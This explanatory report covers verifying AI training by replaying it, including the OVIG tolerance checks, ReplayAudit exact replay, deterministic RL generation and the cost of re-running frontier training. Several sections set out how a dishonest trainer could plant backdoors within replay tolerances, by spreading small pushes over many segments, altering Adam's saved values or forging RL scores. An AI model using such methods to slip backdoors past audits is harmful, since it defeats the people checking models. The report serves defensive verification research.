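To set the threshold, the checker has to measure the variation between runs directly. The error bars that developers usually publish with benchmark scores show how much a score might change with a different sample of questions, but the checker gives both models the same questions. On HellaSwag, Madaan and colleagues put this margin at 0.93 points, much more than the variation between runs. But in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, retraining the same model with a new seed changed the results about twice as much as the usual error bar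 suggested.

Comparing two finished models can also show whether they came from the same pretraining run. In the jailbreak study, the pattern of non-refusal rates matched each model to the other model from its own pretraining run in all 75 cases. With fifty randomly chosen prompts, the match was correct 98% of the time. This could expose someone who claims to have pretrained a model but took another developer's and repeated the post-training. Chang and colleagues tested this with only one post-training method, so different post-training might hide the match.

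The same method was much worse at identifying the data. Even with references averaged over four models per dataset, it picked the right dataset for 24 of 50 models (48%, compared with 4% expected by chance). The method also requires training models on every candidate dataset, and a trainer who used secret data would not tell the checker which datasets to try.

A narrow backdoor is harder still to detect. Even if the test prompts included its trigger, the two models would disagree sharply on only a few prompts, and so do models from two honest runs. Someone who saw the original model encourage political violence would have good reason to investigate, but comparing it with the retrained model would add little evidence.

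A full retraining gives the checker a second model that the original trainer never touched. If the declared data and code are clean, the checker could use that model and discard the suspect one. The new model would still need its own safety tests, because jailbreaks that fail on the original may work on it.

Replaying training from saved checkpoints avoids most of these problems. The two computations have only a few steps to drift apart, so the checker can compare the weights directly instead of relying on test scores, but must still allow for numerical noise within each segment. Repeating only the post-training from a shared base model also gives much closer agreement. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the corrected correlation was 0.9999 when the seed was the same.

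## Tampering small enough to pass as numerical noise

A checker who replays a segment on a different GPU has to accept small differences, so a trainer who knows the tolerance could try to keep a deliberate change just inside it. *OVIG* tests this most directly, using a scheme for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune an open model. The trainer commits to the saved states at the ends of equal segments. Several checkers then replay a random sample of the segments and vote on whether to accept the run. Everyone can use ordinary software, and the checkers' GPUs can differ from the trainer's.

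### Measuring honest noise on ten GPUs

Before the real run, someone trustworthy has to find out how much honest replays differ. OVIG's developers did this with ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train honestly for a short time and record the weights at the end of each segment.
2. Replay each segment on each GPU.
3. On the same GPU, compute the gradient for one batch of data twice, using the recorded end weights and then the replayed ones.
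4. For each weight, take the difference between the two gradient values, and keep the largest difference from any segment or GPU.
5. Sort these largest differences and take 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. Multiply each by three to get its limit.

If the 50th percentile is 2 millionths and the 100th (the largest difference) is 40 millionths, the limits are 6 and 120 millionths. In an audit, the checker computes the same percentiles for each sampled segment and rejects the segment if any percentile exceeds its limit. Another 23 limits apply to the differences as a share of the gradient's size.

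In the main test on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, the developers compared gradients for 24.9 million of the weights. Computing percentiles for all of these gradients took 7.3 seconds per step, so they used a random sample of 200,000, which took about 0.04 seconds. The checker draws the sample after the trainer has committed to the record. If tampering affected only 100 of the gradient values, the sample would have a 55% chance of including at least one affected value.

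The factor of three allows for noise from honest training that the short calibration missed, but it also gives a dishonest trainer more room to tamper. Yao and colleagues, a group that includes OVIG's developers, had used the same factor in their earlier scheme for checking the outputs of finished models. They measured how far an attacker could push Qwen3-8B towards a chosen wrong word without exceeding the tolerance. No attack succeeded with either the original or the tripled tolerance, but for the easiest targets, the attacker closed an average of 4.2% of the gap with the original and 11% with the tripled one.

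### Why OVIG compares gradients

The original Proof-of-Learning scheme of Jia and colleagues compares two sets of weights by a single distance, which can't show how the error is spread. Suppose a model has a million weights. If every weight is off by 0.001, the distance is

√(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1

If many weights in the re-run model differ from the original by up to 0.001 each, the total distance between the two models can be 1. If one weight is off by 1 and the rest match exactly, the distance is also 1. The first pattern looks like rounding, while the second looks more like tampering. Percentiles of the weight differences distinguish them, because the largest difference (the 100th percentile) is 0.001 in the first case and 1 in the second.

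OVIG's developers give two reasons for comparing gradients instead of weights. Some training rules shrink large gradients before applying them, so tampering may leave only a faint trace in the weights. Gradients also reflect how much a change in the weights matters to the loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and the loss is

½ × (100a² + 0.01b²)

The gradient is 100a for the first weight and 0.01b for the second. Raising a by 0.001 changes the first gradient by 0.1, but raising b by the same amount changes the second by only 0.00001. A measure of distance between weights would give the same value for both changes.

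This could also be a weakness. A trainer could move b 10,000 times as far as a before the gradient changed by the same amount. The checker computes gradients on the declared data, and a backdoor should have little effect on such ordinary data. A trainer might therefore look for changes that, like b, have little effect on these gradients but strongly affect the model's answers to prompts containing the backdoor's trigger. OVIG's developers did not test this kind of attack, so it is unclear whether such changes are easy to find.

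### How often honest trainers fail

To measure false rejections, the developers calibrated the limits on 100 honest steps and then replayed the next 3,000. They did this for seven set-ups, using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the factor of three, the highest rate of false rejections was 0.433%, or 13 steps out of 3,000. Honest differences were largest early in training, so limits set at the beginning remained loose later.

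They also tried reusing limits from one fine-tuning job for another, this time with the factor of three. Limits from fine-tuning on mathematics problems wrongly rejected 11 of 1,000 honest segments when the trainer used general instructions instead. Swapping the two datasets caused no false rejections, and neither did switching the checker's GPU among three NVIDIA models.

A 1.1% failure rate is a problem because one failed segment is enough to reject a run. If a checker replayed 25 segments and each had an independent 1.1% chance of failing, an honest trainer would fail the audit 24% of the time. The developers' financial calculations assume that an honest trainer fails the audit 0.5% of the time. A checker should therefore calibrate on the data that the trainer will actually use.

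Other numerical software has the same difficulty, because the size of honest errors depends on the inputs. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, tested routines that language models run on GPUs. For one routine, correct versions needed a tolerance 20 times as large on awkward inputs as on typical ones. When the inputs changed, tests with tolerances tuned in advance rejected up to 30% of correct runs. Shi also estimated from the history of 11 open-source libraries that developers had loosened their test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. Complaints from honest trainers could lead a checker to loosen its tolerances too.

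### Steering a model towards chosen wrong answers

OVIG's developers then tested whether a trainer could make a model give particular wrong answers without exceeding the tolerance. They chose 100 examples that an honestly trained model got right by the smallest margins, and the trainer's aim was to make the model prefer its second choice. At each of 100 training steps, the trainer used

tampered gradient = honest gradient + λ × target gradient

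The target gradient pushes the model towards the wrong answers, and λ (from 0 to 1) sets how strongly. For each type of check, the trainer searched for the largest λ that would pass. The results therefore show how much tampering each tolerance allows when the checker examines the tampered steps. A spot check might miss those steps.

One of the checks was RTTD, from Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*. In RTTD, several cloud companies train the same segment, and the customer looks for a server whose model behaves differently from the others. The results on Qwen3-4B were:

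| Check | Largest λ that passed | Average rise in the wrong answer's score | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit below 1 | 0.618 | 86% |
| Memorisation test | About 1 | 0.29 | 86% |
| RTTD | About 0.1 | 0.01 | 64% |
| Proof-of-Learning, one-step segments | About 0.0001 | 0.00013 | 0% |
| OVIG, one-step segments | About 0.000001 | 0.0000015 | 0% |

The developers used simplified versions of the rival checks, so these figures may not show how well the full systems would do. For instance, Choi and colleagues combine the memorisation test with replay. In an earlier test by its creators, RTTD identified 99.6% of malicious servers. Half the servers in that test planted backdoors, which is a much less subtle change than nudging answers that were already close calls.

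Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the tampering. In a separate test, the trainer picked ten targets and, for each one, altered 100 randomly chosen steps of a 10,000-step run, apparently with no limit on λ. All ten targets switched to the wrong answer. The accuracy of ResNet-152, an image classifier, fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy at predicting the next token rose by 0.02 percentage points.

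The developers also simulated a trainer who cuts corners, for instance by skipping a tenth of each batch or reusing an old gradient. OVIG's check rejected every altered segment and no honest ones. When segments were one step long, the differences in the altered ones were typically hundreds to millions of times larger than the limits.

### Where Proof-of-Learning fails

Proof-of-Learning's 0% applies only to Qwen3-4B with very short segments. The check did worse on other models and with longer segments:

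| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

These are the shares of attacks that succeeded under Proof-of-Learning's comparison. Under OVIG's, none succeeded for any of these models or segment lengths.

The checker has to allow a larger distance for longer segments, and the trainer can use the extra room to push the model in a chosen direction. Short segments avoid this but need far more storage. In OVIG's example of a million-step run, saving the state after every step would take about 90 terabytes (in binary units), compared with 46 gigabytes for saving it every 2,000 steps.

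OVIG's long segments may not work as well in pretraining, where Chang and colleagues saw identical runs drift apart quickly. Most of OVIG's calibration tests trained only a small part of an existing model, which probably keeps honest replays closer together. The tests also seem to have used 32-bit arithmetic, since one simulated cheat was an undeclared switch to a 16-bit format. The 16-bit and 8-bit formats common in large runs would produce more noise.

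### What OVIG's tests leave out

OVIG is designed to detect only deviations that show up in the gradients. The developers also leave attacks on the optimizer's saved values out of its scope, although they describe how checkers would compare those values. The overhead measurements and the tests of whether limits can be reused were run with plain gradient descent, which has no such values. Most large models are trained with Adam, which does.

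A trainer could alter later updates by tampering with Adam's saved values. With its usual setting, Adam updates its running average of gradients by adding 0.9 of the old average to 0.1 of the new gradient. If the trainer secretly adds an amount d to the saved average, later averages rise by 0.9d, 0.81d, 0.729d and so on, for a total of 9d. Adding d to a single gradient would raise them by a total of only d. This calculation ignores Adam's second average, which also affects the size of each update.

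The alteration leaves the weights at that checkpoint unchanged, so comparing weights or gradients there would not detect it. A replay of the next segment would start from the altered average and reproduce the trainer's results. The checker has to compare the optimizer values directly to detect the change, and the tolerance for that comparison needs its own tests.

The targeted attack also tried only one obvious direction, the target gradient, and varied only the strength. A more capable attacker could search for the direction that does the most harm without exceeding the limits. Yao and colleagues had used a broader search against finished models, adjusting many intermediate results at once. It failed against their measured tolerances, but up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B got past looser limits calculated from the theory of rounding errors. Nobody has reported a comparable search against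 OVIG's limits on training.

OVIG's 0% applies only to segments that the checker replays, and a 5% spot check would usually miss a single altered segment. To deter this, OVIG requires the trainer to put down a deposit, which they lose if a segment fails. By OVIG's formula, the deposit in this case would have to be about 21 times what the trainer would gain from a successful backdoor, even before counting any savings from skipped work. The deposit could be hard to set for a trainer whose motive is political.

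### How small changes could add up

Replay restarts each segment from the trainer's recorded state, so the checker never measures the total effect of small changes made in earlier segments. A trainer could alter every segment slightly and keep each change within the tolerance. Replaying more segments would not help, because every one would pass.

The following is reasoning from simple statistics, not a measured result. Suppose rounding moves a weight by about e at each step, with an independent random direction each time. Many of these movements cancel out, and after n steps the total is typically about

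e × √n

If the trainer instead pushes the weight by b in the same direction at each step, nothing cancels, and the total is

b × n

If the push at each step is a tenth as large as the rounding error, the two have moved the weight equally far after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the push has moved it ten times as far as rounding.

Work on long sums supports the square-root rule. In *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products*, Ipsen and Zhou (2019) proved bounds on rounding error that grow with the square root of the number of terms, under stated assumptions about randomness. Shi reports that square-root growth fits observed errors much better than linear growth. But training is more complicated than a sum, and rounding noise in an honest run may grow much faster than the square root, given the exponential growth that Kwok and colleagues saw early in training.

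Rounding errors can also lean in one direction. In Shi's tests, one correct routine erred in the same direction in every run. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces the collapse of some training runs to rounding errors in attention that were mostly negative and accumulated. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) describes a related failure that appears without warning and only late in training. These failures came from ordinary rounding, and they show that tiny errors in a consistent direction can ruin a run, though making a model behave in a chosen way is harder.

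OVIG's results suggest roughly how long a slow attack would take. After 100 steps within OVIG's limits, the typical attack on Qwen3-4B raised the wrong answer's score by about 0.0014% of the increase needed. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, the attack would need about 7 million steps. The push that passed Proof-of-Learning's one-step check was about 100 times stronger. At that strength, the attack would need very roughly 100,000 steps, about as many as in Open-1B's run. Later training could undo some of the effect, and a better choice of direction could speed up the attack.

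In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, a separate study of outsourced fine-tuning, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest change to a model's weights that would plant a backdoor. Even when the backdoor had to work on only one example, the change was orders of magnitude larger than the error from replaying honest training. They concluded that a trainer could not exploit the tolerance for differences in weights. But they tested only a single large change, not one spread over many segments. If a backdoor needed 1,000 times the tolerated difference, a trainer might spread it over 1,000 segments.

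They did find a weakness in checks of a finished model's outputs. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numerical error in an honest run was often as large as the changes needed to alter an answer. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, making it too small to hide a change useful to an attacker.

### Looking for a consistent push

A checker could look for tampering that pushes results in the same direction across many segments. OVIG's comparison ignores the direction of each difference, so a consistent push looks the same as random noise of equal size. If the checker kept the directions and averaged the differences over m segments, independent noise would shrink by a factor of √m, while the push would remain. A push a tenth as large as the original noise would be twice as large as the remaining noise after about 400 segments. Shi warns that this kind of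 test could reject honest work, because correct routines can also err consistently in one direction. The checker would have to measure that bias in advance.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a scheme for checking privacy-preserving training with secure hardware, which gives the trainer a limited budget for differences below the threshold. A trainer who repeatedly stays just under the threshold on checked steps soon uses up the budget, while an honest run uses little of it. This limits how much tampering can build up in the checked steps, but very slight tampering might still resemble honest use of the budget.

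### Exact matching leaves no room

Shi points out that any check accepting every result an honest machine could produce must also accept a tampered result within that range. Choosing better measurements can narrow the range, but only exact matching reduces it to a single result. With exact matching, the trainer cannot hide tampering by spreading it over many segments, provided the check covers the optimizer values as well as the weights.

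Exact matching also removes the need to calibrate a tolerance for each new dataset or GPU. In *ReplayAudit*, all 1,800 replayed fine-tuning steps matched bit for bit, across two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. But the trainer and the checker both need software that supports exact matching, which made Open-1B's training about five times slower. Not counting calibration, OVIG added 14.3% to the total computation when five checkers each replayed 5% of the run in 2,000-step segments.

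## Re-running only the post-training stages

A checker can avoid repeating pretraining by starting from the model it produced. The trainer publishes a hash of this saved model, the base checkpoint, and the checker re-runs only the training that followed. Much of a model's behaviour comes from those later stages, and a backdoor could too. For example, Lamerton and Roger made secretly loyal models by training finished models on about 60,000 extra conversations. Repeated runs of post-training also give more similar results than repeated runs of pretraining. In Chang and colleagues' study, models that shared a base had a corrected correlation of 0.984 even when their post-training seeds differed.

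*OVIG* also tests its tolerance on fine-tuning. *ReplayAudit* instead requires an exact match, and is meant for a client who sends data and instructions to an outside company. The company is the trainer, and the client, or someone the client appoints, is the checker.

ReplayAudit's tests used LoRA, a way to fine-tune a model without changing its original weights. For each large matrix W₀ that it adapts, training adjusts two small matrices, A and B, and the model then uses

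W = W₀ + c × B × A

where c is a constant. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At the size used in the tests, A and B together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Checkpoints are therefore small. For a model with 7 billion weights, each took up about 61 megabytes, compared with 98 gigabytes for a full training state. A company that adjusts all the weights in post-training would lose this advantage.

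### The five phases of an audit

1. **Agreement.** The client and the trainer fix the base model, the settings, the dataset and the rule for choosing which steps to check. The trainer saves the starting state.
2. **Training.** The trainer hashes a record of every step and saves the complete training state at regular intervals, every five steps in the main tests.
3. **Sealing.** After the last step, the trainer publishes hashes that fix all the records and the final weights. The checker confirms receipt.
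4. **Drawing.** The checker combines the sealed record with a public random number released afterwards, and uses the result to draw the steps.
5. **Replay.** For each drawn step, the checker loads the last checkpoint before it, replays every step up to and including it, and compares the results with the records.

The working prototype is simpler than this design. The checker's own computer supplies the random numbers, and the software checks each batch's hash and position but does not prove that the batch came from the agreed dataset.

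Each record has to identify the base model and settings, the step number, the training state before and after the step, the batch, and the previous record. It also includes the loss, the size of the update and the learning rate that the trainer reports. ReplayAudit's developers examined what happens when a record leaves something out:

- Without the fingerprint of the base model and settings, a trainer could use a different base model, such as a smaller one that needs less computation.
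- Without the batch, a trainer could use undeclared data.
- Without the checkpoint, a trainer could forge the one for the last block of steps.

The replay also has to start from a saved checkpoint. If a trainer makes up the weights after step 7 and then computes step 8 honestly from them, replaying step 8 alone gives a match, but replaying from the checkpoint at step 5 exposes the false weights at step 7. An earlier version of the developers' software did not require starting from a checkpoint and accepted forged evidence in a test of this kind.

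### What exact replay cost

The developers replayed 900 steps each from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 300 from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. All 2,100 steps matched the originals bit for bit. The checker needed the same type of GPU and software as the trainer.

Deterministic software made each step take 9–11% longer in these runs, which used 512-token passages. The slowdown grows with passage length. In a separate benchmark on the 7-billion-weight model, the whole system added 13% at 512 tokens, 26% at 1,024 and 50% at 2,048. Hashing and saving checkpoints accounted for less than one percentage point of this. Post-training on long conversations or large pieces of code would therefore slow down by much more than 11%.

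In a complete test on a 100-step run, the trainer reported a false loss at step 19 and a false update size at step 35, and skipped the update at step 51. The checker sampled ten steps, accepted the first seven and stopped at step 35, where the trainer had reported an update size of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Separate replays of steps 19 and 51 also exposed the cheating.

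### Aiming the checks at unusual steps

ReplayAudit's developers tried to reduce the number of replays by concentrating on steps that look unusual. They score each step by

|loss change − median| / spread + |update size − median| / spread

where the medians and spreads come from the whole run. The checker draws most of the sample from the top 15% of scores and the rest from all remaining steps. In a 200-step run with ten checks, that means eight from the top 30 steps and two from the other 192 still available.

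The test used six runs of the 7-billion-weight model, each with five altered steps. In three runs the trainer multiplied the learning rate by four at those steps, and the top group contained 9 of the 15 altered steps. In the other three the trainer skipped the updates at those steps, and the top group contained only 1 of the 15.

With three of five altered steps in the top group, the chance that all eight checks there miss them is 0.379, and the chance that the other two checks miss as well is 0.948. The chance of drawing at least one is therefore

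1 − 0.379 × 0.948 ≈ 64%

When none of the altered steps is in the top group, the aimed sample has only a 5% chance, compared with 23% for a purely random sample of ten.

Skipped updates may have escaped detection because they differ less from normal updates than those made with a quadrupled learning rate. If a normal update has size 1, quadrupling the learning rate gives about 4, a difference of 3, while skipping the update gives 0, a difference of only 1. The learning rate also falls during the run, so honest updates become small too.

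The developers then timed complete audits of a 100-step run on a 1.5-billion-weight model. They chose each sample size to give at least a 90% chance of drawing an altered step:

| Cheating the sample was meant to catch | Random sample | Aimed sample | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate quadrupled at 5 steps | 37 steps, 265 s | 12 steps, 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate quadrupled at 10 steps | 20 steps, 189 s | 6 steps, 63 s | −67% |
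| 5 skipped updates | 37 steps, 265 s | 46 steps, 365 s | +38% |

A real checker could not choose these sample sizes, because they depend on knowing how many steps the trainer altered and how many of those rank near the top. The savings also look smaller when compared with a full replay. The developers' timings imply that replaying all 100 steps once, in order, would take about 190 seconds and catch every alteration. The random sample of 37 steps took longer because the software replays each sampled step separately and repeats the stretches where they overlap.

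The trainer also records the measurements that determine the ranking. When the developers replaced the figures at altered steps with smoothed ones, none of those steps remained in the top group. The aimed method then needed 92 checks for a 90% chance of detection, compared with 74 for random sampling. Random sampling therefore seems safer when the trainer expects an audit.

The developers included a negative control, in which the trainer uses poisoned data but declares it. The audit detected none of these cases. This result was guaranteed, because the simulation's rules count declared data as valid.

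### When the model writes its own training data

ReplayAudit's tests used data that existed before training began. Reinforcement learning (RL), now a common part of post-training, instead trains the model on its own answers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. A check of post-training that left out RL would have a serious gap.

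SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes the usual training loop. One program, the generator, uses the current model to write answers. A grader scores them, for example by running the model's code in an isolated environment and counting the tests it passes. Another program uses the scored answers to update the weights, then sends the new weights back to the generator.

In GRPO, a common RL method, the generator writes several answers to each prompt, and the update depends on how each answer's score compares with the group's average. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so in the simplest version the first answer gets a weight of +0.75 and the others get −0.25 each. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the rest less likely. A dishonest trainer can therefore tamper with the scores as well as the text. For example, changing the second score to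 1 raises the average to 0.5 and that answer's weight to +0.5, so training now makes it more likely.

A checker could replay only the weight updates, treating the logged answers and scores as an ordinary dataset. The checker then doesn't have to generate any answers, but the replay cannot show that the model wrote the logged answers or that the grader gave those scores. A trainer could write a few hundred poisoned answers by hand, record top scores for them, and still pass the check.

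To rule this out, the checker has to regenerate the answers from the recorded weights and grade them again. The trainer must also fix the random seeds for generation in advance, because otherwise it could generate a hundred genuine answers to a prompt and log only those that push the model in the desired direction.

### Generating the same answer twice

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt even at "temperature 0", the setting where they always choose the most probable next token. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same. Then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

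The main cause is that the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, varies with how busy the server is and affects rounding. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first. Everything after that token may then differ. Thinking Machines wrote routines that add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the routines increased generation time from 26 to 42 seconds.

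RL needs varied answers, so the generator normally chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, makes these choices repeatable. SGLang uses a seed to compute a random-looking number for each possible token, adds it to the model's score for that token, and chooses the token with the highest total, so anyone with the same scores and seed gets the same token. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and the seed gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, and SGLang chooses the second token.

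Two independent RL runs on a model with 8 billion weights produced identical curves when they used SGLang's deterministic mode with deterministic training software. This is good evidence of repeatability, though LMSYS did not report comparing the final weights bit for bit. The deterministic mode was 34% slower on average than SGLang's normal mode.

A checker with fewer GPUs than the original trainers faces a further problem, because results also change with the number of GPUs that share each matrix. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes this effect and offers routines that remove it. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) found that, even with batch-size effects removed, changing from four GPUs to two left a gap in token probabilities 98% as large as the gap between an ordinary generator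 and an ordinary training program.

### Exact generation at almost no extra cost

Zhu and colleagues built UniMatch, a system in which the generator and the training program can divide the work among GPUs differently and still compute the same probabilities. Where possible, each GPU calculates complete sums, which avoids having to add partial results. Elsewhere, UniMatch adds partial results as whole numbers, as Open-1B's software does in its matrix multiplications.

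In a test of 300 RL steps on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, the two programs agreed exactly on all 16.6 billion tokens of the model's answers, whereas the unmodified programs disagreed on 88% of tokens. Across two models, a step took 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as with the unmodified programs. An earlier exact system had taken 7 to 11 times as long.

Trainers have their own reasons to want this agreement, because when the two programs disagree, the model learns from answers with slightly wrong probabilities, and the errors can build up. In Zhu and colleagues' ordinary run, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by the end, while the UniMatch run reached 36.7%. These were single runs, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found that the mismatch alone can destabilise training. It also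 found that carefully chosen corrections can work almost as well as exact agreement, so trainers may not need the programs to match exactly.

UniMatch could also make logged answers easier to check. Generating text is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, but when the whole answer is already in the log, one forward pass gives the scores at every position. The checker could add the numbers from the declared seed to these scores and confirm that each logged token has the highest total. Replaying the update requires a forward pass over the answers anyway. The check should work if that pass gives exactly the same scores as the original generation, which UniMatch provides, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it as an audit.

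UniMatch's guarantee covers only forward passes. The complete update is still not reproducible, because the gradients for attention depend on how the GPUs divide long texts. LMSYS used an older version of the attention routine to get a deterministic backward pass. An exact replay of RL would need UniMatch's forward pass and a deterministic backward pass to work together, on GPUs that produce the same bits for each instruction.

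### Graders, tools and timing

Regrading is simplest when the grader runs tests, provided the checker has the same isolated environment and software versions. Even then, a program that only just meets a time limit on one machine may fail on another. If the grader is a language model, the checker needs the grader's weights and instructions, and the scores can vary with server load unless the grader generates deterministically. The checker cannot repeat human ratings, so it has to rely on the logged ones or ask for evidence of who gave them.

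A matching score does not make the grader trustworthy. A trainer could declare a grader that gives top marks to harmful answers whenever a trigger appears. Every replay would match, as with declared poisoned data, so someone would have to examine the grader to find the problem.

Tools bring in data from outside the model. Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, lets its model edit code, search files and run terminal commands during RL. A checker can repeat most of this with a copy of the original files and programs. A live website may have changed since training, so the checker would have to use the logged response, which the trainer could have invented.

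Cursor also trains asynchronously, so generation continues while the weights are changing. This keeps the GPUs busy, but answers may come from older versions of the model, and which answers are ready for the next update can depend on timing. The trainer would need to log which weights produced each part of each answer and which answers went into each update. With that log, the checker could reproduce the training without reproducing the original timing.

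### How much computation this option saves

Skipping pretraining saves a smaller share of the compute than it once did. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model made by scaling up RL by a factor of 20 on the same base model. Post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model, so repeating all the post-training for a model like this would take more than half the total compute.

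RL also uses hardware less efficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a GPU's theoretical speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining, because so much of the work is generation. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same amount of arithmetic takes twice as much GPU time in RL.

Spot checks are awkward too, because RL runs can have few, very large steps. Zhu and colleagues' run had 300 steps, each with 8,192 answers and about 55 million tokens, so checking 1% of the steps would cover only three. The checker can instead sample answers within a step, since each can be checked separately, but confirming the weight update still requires processing all of that step's answers.

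### A base altered before it was fixed

Replaying the post-training cannot reveal what the trainer did to the base model before publishing its hash because, as ReplayAudit's developers note, a valid hash does not certify the history before a checkpoint. A trainer could plant a backdoor, call the result the base checkpoint, and then carry out every later step honestly. Hu and colleagues showed experimentally that some backdoors planted in pretraining survive ordinary post-training.

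A hidden change to a base model could carry over into every model built on it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone. Re-running each model's post-training would have missed a hidden change to GPT-4o.

Starting from a public model leaves less of the training unchecked. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model. Anyone can hash the published weights and check that a trainer started from them, so the trainer could not have secretly altered the base after its release. Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further on code-heavy text before starting RL, and a checker would have to replay that stage as well. Even a perfect match would leave the work of Kimi's original developers unchecked. Outsiders can replay the pretraining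 of another base model, Open-1B, but it is far too small to compete with these models.

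## Re-running a frontier model's training: cost, access and proposals

To check a commercial model's base as well as its post-training, a second team would have to repeat pretraining at the scale of the largest developers. The team would need a lot of hardware and access to the original trainer's most closely guarded data, code and weights.

### What 10^26 operations cost

A US executive order, revoked in 2025, used 10^26 training operations as a threshold for the largest models, so a run of that size makes a convenient example. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training reaches 40% of that speed, the run takes

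10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 GPU-seconds ≈ 69 million GPU-hours

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish in 29 days.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is a planning figure rather than a market quote and may be low. By the same method, training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights and took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, should have cost $53 million. The published estimates cited in the paper range from $60 million to $120 million.

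| | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 69 million | $139 million |
| Complete re-run | another 69 million | another $139 million |
| 1% spot check | 0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| Original run, five times slower | 347 million | $694 million |
| 1% spot check, five times slower | 3.5 million | $7 million |

The last two rows assume the fivefold slowdown that Open-1B's developers accepted so that different kinds of hardware could reproduce their numbers. The slowdown would add $556 million to the cost of the original run, four times the cost of a complete re-run at normal speed, and training would take nearly five months. A checker who uses the same GPU model as the trainer could avoid most of this expense.

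### Trading storage for computation

At 14 bytes per weight, the training state of a model with a trillion weights takes 14 terabytes. Just holding it in memory takes 175 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Saving it 1,000 times during the run takes 14 petabytes of storage. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget $50,000 a year to store 81 terabytes, and at that rate 14 petabytes would cost about $8.6 million a year.

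With 1,000 checkpoints, each segment takes 69,000 GPU-hours to replay, or about three days on 1,000 GPUs, and a 1% check covers only ten segments, which is too few to establish much. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that confidence depends on the number of samples checked, not on their share of the total. If 300 random samples all pass, the checker can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the total is false.

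With only 1,000 segments to draw from, replaying about 260 is enough for the same confidence, but they make up a quarter of the run and cost $36 million to replay. If the run had a million steps and the checker could replay single steps, replaying 300 of them would cost about $42,000. But saving the training state at every step would take 14 exabytes of storage, which would cost $8.6 billion a year at the same storage price.

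The trainer could instead hash the state at every step but save the full state only 1,000 times. When the checker draws a step, the trainer restarts from the last saved state before it, computes forward to the drawn step, and hands over the resulting state, which must match the published hash. For 300 draws, the trainer would repeat about 14% of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also suggest regenerating states from checkpoints. This works only if the trainer's own hardware can repeat the run exactly.

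### Can a large run repeat exactly?

Repeatable training also helps the trainers themselves, because a step that gives a different result when re-run can expose a faulty chip or a software bug. Supporters of replay point out that DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use deterministic software in production training. DeepSeek has described the resulting slowdown as minimal, and Thinking Machines has put it at 5%.

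Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured similar figures when they trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. Deterministic software lengthened each training step by 1.6% with passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of attention. These slowdowns are far smaller than Open-1B's because the results only have to repeat on the same kind of hardware.

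The eight GPUs in that test stored different parts of the model, but each GPU did whole matrix multiplications. Trainers of larger models often also split single matrices among the GPUs in a machine, which then add up their partial results at every layer. In the researchers' tests, NVIDIA's communication library did not give repeatable sums for messages above 128 megabytes. The settings that made the sums repeatable cut the connection's speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers propose writing a special routine for this step but have not reported building one.

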